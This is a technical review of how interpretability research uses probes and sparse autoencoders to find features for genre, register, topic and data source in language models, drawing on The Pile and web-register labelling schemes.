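# Genre, Register and Data-Source Features in Language Models

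## How features are read out of a language model

A language model uses the words so far to assign a probability to every word that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. The likely next word depends a lot on the kind of text. After "the", a contract is likely to continue with "lessee" or "parties", and a proof with "theorem" or "remainder". A model that tracks what kind of text it is in will make fewer mistakes, which training rewards.

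Researchers have found many signals inside language models that indicate the kind of text being processed. In a clear early example, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-billion-parameter model that is active on the word "return" in Go code but inactive on the same word in other programming languages. It is still unclear which kinds of text have such signals, whether the same signals appear in other models or in a second training run, and whether the model's predictions depend on them or they merely accompany the text.

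### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their output back into it, so later layers can use anything an earlier layer adds. After the last layer, the model compares the final state of the stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities.

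The feed-forward part expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a function that sets negative numbers to zero or close to it, then shrinks the list again. Each coordinate of the longer list is called a neuron. The smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so there is no particular reason to expect one of its coordinates to mean anything.

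### Features as directions

The Go neuron seems to respond to one property of the text, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. On this view a feature is a direction: a fixed pattern across many coordinates, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. A space of *n* coordinates has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at any moment, a model can store far more features than it has coordinates and put up with a little interference. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues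 (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where **x** is the activation, the **f**ⱼ are the feature directions, and nearly all the strengths *a*ⱼ are zero on any given token.

Features for different kinds of text are good candidates for sharing neurons, since a passage is seldom two kinds at once. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both Python code and romance novels, with other information in the residual stream determining which is present. They also found superposition in a real model. Three neurons in one layer each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

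Lack of room is only one reason that neurons are mixed. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a mixed neuron produces a lower loss even without superposition. The loss, the standard measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a model with a single on-off neuron, and text that is equally often in one of four states, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only in the first state, the model predicts that state's token correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two states, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower. Anyone who wants clean signals for contracts or chat logs therefore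 has to look for directions instead of single neurons, and there are two main ways to do that.

### Probes, which need labels

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. The researcher collects texts with known labels, say contracts and other documents, runs the model on them, records the activations **a**, and fits weights **w** and an offset *b* so that

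$$p(\text{contract}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are themselves a direction in activation space. A *k*-sparse probe may use at most *k* neurons, and with *k* = 1 it amounts to a search for the single best neuron. For larger *k* the search gets hard quickly: a layer of only 512 neurons already contains over 22 million possible trios. Gurnee and colleagues mostly relied on a shortcut, in which they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated with fewer.

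Accuracy is a poor score for such a probe. If 100 documents in 1,000 are contracts, a classifier that labels nothing a contract is right 90% of the time. Researchers use precision and recall instead. If a probe flags 120 documents and 90 of them are contracts, its precision, the share of flagged documents that are correct, is 90/120, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of all contracts that it flagged, is 90/100, or 0.90. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.82, and is high only when both are high. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron represents something broader than the label (legal writing in general, perhaps) or several unrelated things. The reverse suggests something narrower, like the definitions clause of a contract.

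The kind of text is a property of a whole passage, so the probe's input is often the average activation over all the passage's tokens. Averaging removes information about which tokens activate a neuron, so a neuron active only on French nouns and one active on all French words can both be labeled "French" neurons.

The choice of counterexamples matters even more. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects the titles of research papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to lower the score much. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that later layers use it.

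### Sparse autoencoders, which need none

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. Nobody tells it which properties to look for. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes a list of strengths **f** from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

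The columns of the decoder matrix *W*_d are the directions, which together make up the dictionary, and the **b** terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ, which penalizes the SAE for every feature it uses. Each direction must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

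SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most strengths at zero:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the penalty to push the others down.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each token and drops the penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* tokens, so that some tokens get more features than others.

A toy case makes the trade-off concrete. Let activations have three numbers and the dictionary four directions, with all offsets at zero:

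| Dictionary feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Contracts | (1, 0, 0) |
| Program code | (0, 1, 0) |
| Chat logs | (0, 0, 1) |
| Mathematical prose | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The model is processing a proof, and the activation is (1.2, 0.1, 1.6). Adding 1.2 of contracts, 0.1 of code and 1.6 of chat rebuilds it exactly. Using 2.0 of mathematical prose alone gives (1.2, 0, 1.6), which misses the second number by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29, and the sparse one has a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.21. The sparse version also describes the text better, since the text is a proof and not a mix of contract, code and chat. The first coordinate is polysemantic, because it is 1.2 both for this proof and for a contract at strength 1.2.

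The encoder still has to find the sparse answer. If it only measures how far the activation extends along each of the four directions, it gets 1.2, 0.1, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the 2.0, which gives the sparse answer. ReLU keeps all four, so it counts the overlap twice and reconstructs (2.4, 0.1, 3.2). To avoid this, the encoder has to learn weights that point partly away from neighbouring features, as Bricken and colleagues observed in theirs. BatchTopK with *k* = 1 and two tokens would keep the two largest of the eight values, even if both came from the same token.

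TopK in its current form comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who point out that the penalty on strengths also shrinks those that should be large. A drawback of a fixed *k* is that every token gets the same number of features, even though some tokens carry much less information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this limit by making features compete across a whole batch of tokens, and found that their SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this competition, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. All the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use BatchTopK sparsity.

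### How far to trust a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrower ones, some of which are active on one word in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics. Less than a year later, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, but it still left a lot out. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions were only as good as if it had been trained with 10% of the computation. A model may therefore represent a kind of text as a direction even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

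Conversely, a dictionary may contain features the model doesn't have. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they tried reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the known directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. This bias may help SAEs find features for common document types, since a feature that is active on most tokens of a common kind of text is by definition frequent, but it makes features for rare genres harder to recover.

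The same team compared ordinary SAEs on real models with versions in which it kept the directions or the encoder at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A good score on the standard tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

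A probe is usually the better tool when the property is known in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found across 113 classification tasks that classifiers built on dictionary features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this is to be expected, because a reconstruction holds less information than the original, and that SAEs are useful when the researcher cannot name the property beforehand. That seems right for document types, since a probe can confirm that patents have a direction of their own only if somebody thought to label patents. The two methods can also be combined. For each of 61 labelled tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a one-feature probe to every feature in a dictionary and took the best score as a sign of whether the dictionary contained the property.

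### Measuring what a feature does

An SAE is trained only on the model's activations, not its predictions, so if a feature changes the predictions in a way that fits its label, that is evidence from outside the training procedure. Three measurements are common, and the toy dictionary can illustrate all of them if its activation feeds directly into the output.

A feature's logit weight for a token is how much one unit of the feature directly adds to that token's score. If the output vector for "theorem" is (0.5, 0, 1.0), the mathematics feature's logit weight for it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1. At strength 2.0, the feature adds 2.2 to the score, which multiplies the odds of "theorem" by about nine relative to any token whose score the feature doesn't change. This direct effect is close to the full effect in a one-layer model, but later layers in a deep model can amplify or cancel it.

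Ablation means removing a feature, or setting a neuron to zero, and comparing the model's predictions before and after. Subtracting 2.0 of the mathematics direction from the toy activation leaves (0, 0.1, 0), and the score for "theorem" drops by 2.2. Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on Arabic script. In one short passage, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and slightly better at predicting the full stop.

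Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation while the model writes. Raising the mathematics feature from 2.0 to 5.0 turns the toy activation into (3.0, 0.1, 4.0). Bricken and colleagues prompted their model with the numbers from one to ten, which have an obvious continuation, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. The model's output changed to match the feature.

Both kinds of edit need some care with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend changing only the feature and leaving the error where it is:

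$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}),$$

where **h** is the activation, *D* the matrix of directions, and **z** and **z**′ the strengths before and after the edit. In the toy ablation, this is why the 0.1 survives. Had the edited reconstruction replaced the whole activation, the 0.1 would have disappeared as well, and the measured change would have mixed the feature's effect with the SAE's mistake.

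Even a careful edit can mislead researchers about whether a model uses a feature. If two features do the same job, removing one may not change the output even though the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues (2024; discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues) showed the opposite error, in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Such an edit shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

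### The Pile

Probes need labels, and for kinds of text many of the labels come from one public corpus. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, assembled 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources as training data for language models. Each document carries the name of its source. The largest, at 18% of the total, is a filtered scrape of the web. Many of the others are much more uniform:

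| Source label | Share of corpus | Mean document size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 8.96% | 46.6 KiB | Research papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| GitHub | 7.59% | 5.3 KiB | Open-source code |
| FreeLaw | 6.12% | 15.1 KiB | Opinions of US courts |
| Stack Exchange | 5.13% | 2.2 KiB | Questions and answers by users |
| USPTO Backgrounds | 3.65% | 4.1 KiB | Background sections of US patents |
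| PubMed Abstracts | 3.07% | 1.3 KiB | Abstracts of biomedical articles |
| Wikipedia (English) | 1.53% | 1.1 KiB | Encyclopedia articles |
| Ubuntu IRC | 0.88% | 545.5 KiB | Chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system |
| Enron Emails | 0.14% | 1.8 KiB | Company email |

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on The Pile, which is also the training data for the Pythia models. Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiments on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found the Go neuron in one of them. The source labels describe the text these models trained on, so it is easy to ask whether a model has a direction for patents. The features also reflect what is in the corpus. Bricken and colleagues found one that is active on the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* inside citations, and worked out that such abbreviations make up at least one in 10,000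 tokens in The Pile.

A source label is a rough guide to the kind of writing. FreeLaw has court opinions but no contracts, the patent source has only one section of each patent, and the web scrape can contain almost any kind of writing. A probe that separates ArXiv from GitHub might be detecting the research article form, mathematical subject matter, or just the backslashes in LaTeX.

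## Genre, register, topic and data source told apart

The research article is a genre, the impersonal way researchers write is a register, mathematics is a topic, and LaTeX commands are traces of a data source. These properties mostly occur together in ordinary text, so a feature that marks one can easily look like a feature for another.

### Definitions

The usual distinction between genre and register comes from Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* (2009), and *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification* (Egbert, Biber and Davies, 2015) summarises that distinction. A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation, which includes who takes part, whether they can answer each other and what they want to achieve. Its characteristic words and grammar recur throughout a text because the situation requires them. People in a discussion,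 for instance, need "I" and "you". A genre is a kind of text with a conventional structure, such as a business letter, which opens with "Dear" and a name and ends with "Sincerely". Such conventions may occur only once in a text, so a page from the middle of a long letter can show the letter's register without showing its genre.

Register traits can be counted. Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988) counted pronouns, passive verbs, nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) and dozens of others. "We ended your contract because you didn't pay us" and "Termination of the agreement was effected on the ground of non-payment" report the same event in different registers. The first has four first- or second-person pronouns, no passives and no nominalisations, while the second has no pronouns, one passive and three nominalisations.

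A document's data source is the place it was collected from. One source can hold many genres, and one genre can come from several sources. For example, The Pile has research articles from ArXiv, PubMed Central (biomedicine) and PhilPapers (philosophy). The source label is not part of the model's input. If a forum user copies a Wikipedia paragraph word for word, the same text now has a new source. A "source feature" can therefore only represent the traces that a source leaves in the text, such as markup, standard notices or a house style.

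Topic is what a text is about. It overlaps somewhat with register, since Biber and Conrad count topic among the characteristics of a situation. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, use a stricter definition, in which a change of register alters vocabulary and syntax but not meaning. This definition suits experiments on models better because it lets researchers vary register and topic independently.

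Language is separate from all of these, since people write contracts and chat in French as well as English. Quality is harder to separate, because measures of quality often include judgements about topic and style. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects web pages for their educational value. The filter raises the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and cuts entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. Copying only its mix of topics and formats, without its choice of individual pages, preserved up to 84% of its benefit to models trained on the result. Another common filter scores pages by their resemblance to a reference corpus of mostly GPT-4 conversations. A feature that seems to represent good writing might therefore represent science or a chatbot's style instead.

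### The label sets

| Scheme | Labels | What a label describes | Who or what assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 22 sources | Where the document came from | The corpus builders |
| CORE, original | 8 registers with dozens of subregisters | Situation of use | Four web users per page |
| CORE, simplified | 9 registers with 16 subregisters | Situation of use | Annotators, then classifiers |
| X-GENRE | 9 categories | Genre, in a loose sense | Classifiers |
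| WebOrganizer | 24 topics and 24 formats | Subject; style, intent and venue | A language model, then small classifiers |

In a pilot for CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English, Egbert and colleagues asked web users to pick a page's register directly, but the users agreed too rarely. The team then replaced the question with a decision tree. Users decided whether the text began as speech or writing, whether it had one author (or co-authors) or several participants, and what its purpose was, such as to narrate, describe, persuade or instruct. Their answers led to a short list of subregisters.

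*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplified scheme for 72,504 documents in 16 languages. Some of the scheme's "registers", such as the recipe and the research article, have conventional structures and are also genres in Biber and Conrad's sense. Work on automatic classification often treats "register" and "genre" as synonyms, as *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) does, so the word a paper uses is little guide to what its labels measure.

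Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a scheme that gives every web page a topic and, separately, a format. Format covers style, intent and venue, so it combines genre and register with a little of the data source. The scheme's instructions cover obvious cases where topic and format could be confused. Under them, a book excerpt about a first date has the topic "social life", not "literature", and a research paper about law does not have the format "legal notices".

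To check that the two labels carry different information, the team computed their normalised mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)},$$

where *H* is the uncertainty about a label and *I* is how much of it disappears once the other label is known. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It came to about 0.10. There are sensible exceptions, such as documentation, which is often about software development.

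Wettig and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the pages into 24 clusters by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes to summarise a document. The clusters overlapped much more with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13), and using 576 clusters hardly changed this. An unsupervised method can miss format even when it picks up topic. SAEs may not share this weakness, because they work on single tokens and have a different training objective. Still, the most prominent groups in a model's activations may not be genres.

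### How much text resists a single label

In the original CORE data, at least three of the four raters chose the same register for 69% of 48,147 web pages. Agreement varied a lot between registers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for interactive discussion and 0.82 for lyrical text, but only 0.36 for opinion and 0.26 for informational persuasion, such as product descriptions.

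Automatic labels give a wide range of figures:

- Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*, labelled a large web corpus, HPLT v2, with the simplified CORE scheme. In English, 23.6% of documents received several labels and 2.5% received none.
- *CLASSLA-web* (2024), a set of corpora in South Slavic languages, uses X-GENRE. Between 92% and 96% of documents received one specific genre, and only 3 to 5% received the label "Mix".
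- The language model behind WebOrganizer was at least 75% confident of the topic on 86% of pages, and of the format on 79%.

Much of this spread comes from the rules for assigning labels. The classifier for HPLT v2 may assign every label that scores above 0.4, so a page can easily get two. The X-GENRE classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its categories, and a document counts as "Mix" only if no category reaches 0.8. The share of web text without a single clear kind could be a twentieth or nearly a third, depending on how it is measured.

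Pages can also be hybrid in different ways. Henriksson and colleagues give the example of a Swedish food blog that opens with a story about breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs. On this page, a narrative feature should switch off and a recipe feature should switch on where the recipe begins. Other pages mix opinion and narrative throughout, so both features should stay active. A probe that uses only the page's average activation cannot distinguish these two kinds of hybrid.

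Label noise also limits probe scores. The best classifiers that Henriksson and colleagues trained levelled off at an F1 of about 0.80 whichever model they used, and passed 0.90 once the team removed documents with uncertain labels. Part of that gain was inevitable, because the team identified uncertain documents by looking for strong disagreement between the labels and a classifier's predictions. Still, a probe that scores 0.80 on CORE may be limited by the labels rather than by what the model represents.

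### Four hard cases

The definitions give different results when one text contains or imitates another. The table shows how an ideal feature of each type would behave.

| Text | Genre | Register | Topic | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion quoted in an encyclopedia article | Encyclopedia article throughout | Judicial prose inside the quotation only | The case, throughout | Encyclopedia throughout |
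| Contract pasted into a forum post | Contract nested inside a forum post | Casual, then contractual | Renting a flat, throughout | Forum throughout |
| One medical fact in a textbook and in a clinical note | Weak evidence from a single sentence | Different | Same | Different only if traces remain |
| Parody of a patent | Patent | Patent | The joke invention | Humour site |

The court opinion is useful for testing features found with The Pile. Suppose a feature is labeled "FreeLaw" because it is active on most tokens from FreeLaw, the source of court opinions. If it is also active inside the quotation, and nowhere else in the encyclopedia article, it marks judicial prose and the source label is wrong.

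Unlike the quotation, the pasted contract is a whole document, with its title, parties and numbered clauses. A contract-genre feature should be active on it, even though the page is a forum post. Single-label schemes handle this badly because they can record only one of the two genres. WebOrganizer chooses the most prominent format, so it could label the forum page a legal notice if the lease is long enough.

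The medical example best separates register from topic. A textbook might contain "Metformin is contraindicated in patients with severe renal impairment", and a clinical note might contain "T2DM, eGFR 22, no metformin". A topic feature for diabetes drugs should be about equally active on both. A register feature should be more active on one than the other, and should show the same difference for other facts written in these two ways.

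The parody exposes a gap in the definition of register, because its situation is comedy but its sentences have the grammar of a patent. The model receives only the sentences, so it is not an error for a patent feature to be active on a good parody, and a second feature might mark the humour. It would be more surprising if a feature were active on real patents but inactive on the parody. This could mean that the model has detected the joke, or only that the parody lacks some patent-office formatting.

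### Labels that are easy for the wrong reason

A probe can rely on any difference between its positive and negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If all the examples are names of people, the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for political content in general. If the negatives are random tokens, it cannot distinguish politicians from people, because few random tokens concern people who are not politicians. Similarly, if a probe for contracts uses novels as negatives, any feature for legal writing can separate the two, whereas separating contracts from statutes and court opinions requires a more specific feature.

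For language labels, Gurnee and colleagues used EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Its languages share one genre and much the same register and topics, so the comparison between French and German is fair. But the result covers only parliamentary French. A neuron for French parliamentary speech and a neuron for French would get the same score, and only other kinds of French text can distinguish them. Mixing corpora is worse, because if the French came from parliament and the English from chat logs, the probe could separate them by genre, register or topic instead of language.

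Many source files open with a copyright notice and licence terms in English legal prose. A probe trained to detect code from the first few hundred tokens of each file could learn to recognise licences instead. These notices can also spoil a search for legal register if the negative examples include code. Gurnee and colleagues found that many of their code neurons are inactive in comments, which is some evidence that those neurons don't depend on licence text.

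Sources also differ in what cleaning leaves behind. Burchell and colleagues used a standard tool to remove boilerplate, the parts of a web page outside its main content, but frequent word sequences showed that a substantial amount remained, particularly from Wikipedia and blogging platforms. Their processing also mistakenly replaced Chinese punctuation with its Latin equivalent, so a probe could use commas to distinguish this corpus from other Chinese text.

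Even document length can indicate a document's source. The mean Wikipedia document in The Pile has roughly 330 tokens and the mean Ubuntu chat log roughly 164,000, assuming the dataset's average of about 0.29 tokens per byte. Random 512-token passages from Wikipedia would usually include the beginning of an article, while passages from the chat logs would almost never include the beginning of a log, so a feature for document beginnings would separate the two sources quite well.

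Labels may depend on information that the probed model never receives. WebOrganizer's labelling model was given each page's web address as well as its text. The small classifiers that imitate it match 91.8% of its confident format labels with the address and 88.9% without it. A probe on the text alone would be at a similar disadvantage.

Topic is the most persistent confound, and it affects work on training data too. Myntti and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on a single register. The model trained on how-to pages did well on physical reasoning but barely beat chance on world knowledge. Instructional language could explain this result, but so could the pages' topics, such as cooking and repairs, and the experiment did not separate the two.

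### Matched contrasts

The remedy is to vary one property while holding the others fixed. Take a feature and measure its mean strength *f* in contracts and forum posts on each of two topics:

| | Renting a flat | Running a football club |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Forum post | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The effect of the kind of text is the difference between the row averages, 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. The effect of topic is the difference between the column averages, 1.15 − 0.95 = 0.2. So this feature mainly follows the kind of text. If the data had contained only contracts about renting and forum posts about football, the researcher would have seen only the values 2.0 and 0.1, and could have attributed the whole difference to either the kind of text or the topic.

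Contracts and forum posts differ in both genre and register, so separating genre from register takes two more versions of a contract. One keeps the title, the parties and the numbered clauses but puts every sentence into plain English. The other keeps the legal sentences but runs them together as ordinary paragraphs. A genre feature should activate more strongly on the first version, and a register feature on the second.

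Data source needs its own controls. Researchers can remove the word sequences that recur across a source and check whether the feature still activates. They can also add Wikipedia boilerplate to a forum post. If the feature then turns on, it is responding to the boilerplate. Another check is to train a probe for research articles on ArXiv and test it on PubMed Central. Success would be good evidence for a genre feature, but failure would be ambiguous because the topics change along with the source.

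Researchers can fill the cells of such a design by sampling real pages or by rewriting texts. Topic and format are nearly independent on the web, so many combinations already exist to sample, although the pages will still differ in content and length. Rewriting keeps the content fixed, but a language model usually does it, and the clinical notes it produces, for example, may resemble a stereotype of the genre more than anything a doctor would write.

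Mishra and colleagues tested whether a probe for factual truth still works after a change of register by having a language model rewrite 500 medical exam items in four registers. They varied specialty and corpus separately, and repeated the register test with a second rewriting model and with questions from real patients. They also kept all versions of a fact together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, a probe could score well on a reworded fact because it had been trained on the same fact.

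## What probes find about the kind of text being read

Some early evidence that language models sort text by kind came from an experiment without probes. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software texts such as manuals. They averaged each sentence's activations in a model's last layer, and a clustering algorithm grouped the averages without labels. They named each cluster after its most common collection and measured purity, the share of sentences whose cluster was named after the collection they came from.

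With five clusters, purity was 88% for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each token, 70% for GPT-2, which uses only the words so far, and 54% for word vectors that ignore context. The researchers had reduced the averages to their main directions of variation before clustering. Without this step, GPT-2 fell to 38%, while BERT hardly changed. With ten clusters instead of five, GPT-2 rose to 85%. Because GPT-2's purity depended so heavily on these choices, a poor clustering is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

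BERT's mistakes give some idea of what the clusters were based on. Some mistakes reflected topic. For example, a subtitle about the International Criminal Court was placed in the law cluster, and a piece of legislation about viruses was placed in the medical one. Others reflected register. The subtitles cluster included 372 sentences from other collections, such as "What is Avonex?" from a medical document. About 61% of these misplaced sentences contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of sentences overall. In the software cluster, more than half of the misplaced sentences contained numbers. So even a close match between a cluster and a collection could be based on topic, register or something more superficial.

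### Single neurons for data sources

Gurnee and colleagues started from labels instead, using nine of The Pile's sources: GitHub, PubMed Abstracts, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, FreeLaw, Hacker News (a technology forum), ArXiv, Enron Emails and the US patent source. Their dataset had 8,413 passages of up to 512 tokens, each from a random place in its document. Each source was a separate yes-or-no task, with about 11% of passages positive. A probe that always predicted yes would have a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 1, giving a baseline F1 of about 0.20.

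The procedure was the same for each source, each layer and each of the seven Pythia models:

1. Average every neuron's activation over the passage.
2. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose averages differ most between the source and the rest.
3. Train probes on fewer and fewer of these neurons, from *k* = 256 down to *k* = 1.
4. Score each probe on passages outside the training set, and report the best layer.

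This search, and similar ones for human and programming languages, found single neurons that are active almost exclusively in one context. One responds to US patent documents. Another, in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, is the Go neuron from the start of this report. Such neurons may help the model distinguish different uses of the same token, such as the "return" keyword that many programming languages share. Most of these context neurons are in the middle layers.

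A few neurons were usually enough to predict a label. Across the team's more than 100 tasks, the best single neuron had an average F1 of about 0.83, and the best eight had about 0.90. But one neuron picked at random averaged 0.57, and eight averaged 0.76. These averages cover parts of speech and facts about people as well as document types, so they are weak evidence about any one source. They do show that information about a text is spread widely through a layer, and that a fairly good score from eight neurons is unremarkable.

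Probes of larger models needed fewer neurons on average to reach a given score. Programming languages followed this trend, but other properties did not. Some contexts have a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while a broad neuron in a small model can be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of capital letters, for which a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The best one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then score lower even though the model had improved.

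A neuron may also respond to text that its label doesn't describe. The French neuron is active on French names in text that isn't French, which is arguably reasonable but isn't what the label means. A random sample could easily miss a second, very rare trigger. The context neurons do matter for prediction, since removing one raises the loss mainly on the kind of text it responds to. A later section examines this effect.

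### What averaging and sampling hide

Averaging a neuron's activations over a passage hides which tokens activate it and can make a very weak signal look strong. Suppose a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and are only 0.2 higher, on average, in patents than elsewhere. With equal numbers of patent and other tokens, a threshold halfway between the two means classifies just 54% of tokens correctly. If the 512 tokens of a passage were independent, averaging them would divide the standard deviation by √512, or about 22.6. The two groups of passages would then be 4.5 standard deviations apart, and the same threshold would classify 99% of passages correctly. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real improvement is smaller, but a neuron that barely distinguishes patent tokens from others could still identify patent passages almost perfectly.

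Another problem is that the probe's input covers the whole passage, whereas the model has to predict the tenth token from the first nine. A high probe score is therefore no evidence that the model identified the text as a patent early enough to improve its predictions.

For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues then recorded the activations of their most promising neurons on every token, inside and outside the target context. The patent, Go and French neurons passed this check, which is much better evidence than the passage scores alone.

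The choice of test tokens can mislead even without averaging, as it did with the neuron for ArXiv paper titles, which was also active on section titles. An invented example shows how it could score so well. In a text of 100,000 tokens, 400 are in paper titles and 500 are in section titles, and the neuron is active on those 900 and no others. A test set of the 400 paper-title tokens and 1,200 random others would contain only about six section-title tokens, so precision would be about 400/406 and F1 about 0.99. On the full text, precision would be 400/900, or 0.44.

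### Genres and registers of passages

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, studied Mistral-7B using labels closer to genre and register than The Pile's. For their first dataset, a chat version of the model wrote texts in response to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided the texts into passages and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed the mislabelled passages. The second dataset had 23,323 web texts from CORE, with the original registers merged into eight groups.

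The team averaged activations over each passage and trained several standard classifiers on every layer. The best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on the synthetic passages and 0.71 on CORE. Macro F1 is the mean of the categories' F1 scores, so the 214 instructional texts in CORE counted as much as the 6,992 news reports.

The lower score is probably more informative. A request for a story and a request for a C++ class lead to texts that differ in topic, layout and vocabulary, so a probe has many easy ways to tell them apart. CORE's categories are more alike, and people often disagree about them. Henriksson and colleagues' purpose-built classifiers levelled off at about 0.80 on a related set of labels, so 0.71 is respectable for simple classifiers on a general model's activations.

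Scores in Mistral rose with depth, although Gurnee and colleagues found their context neurons mostly in the middle layers. The two results are compatible because Gurnee's team looked for individual neurons, whereas these classifiers could combine everything in a layer's output or in the residual stream, where information from earlier layers can persist.

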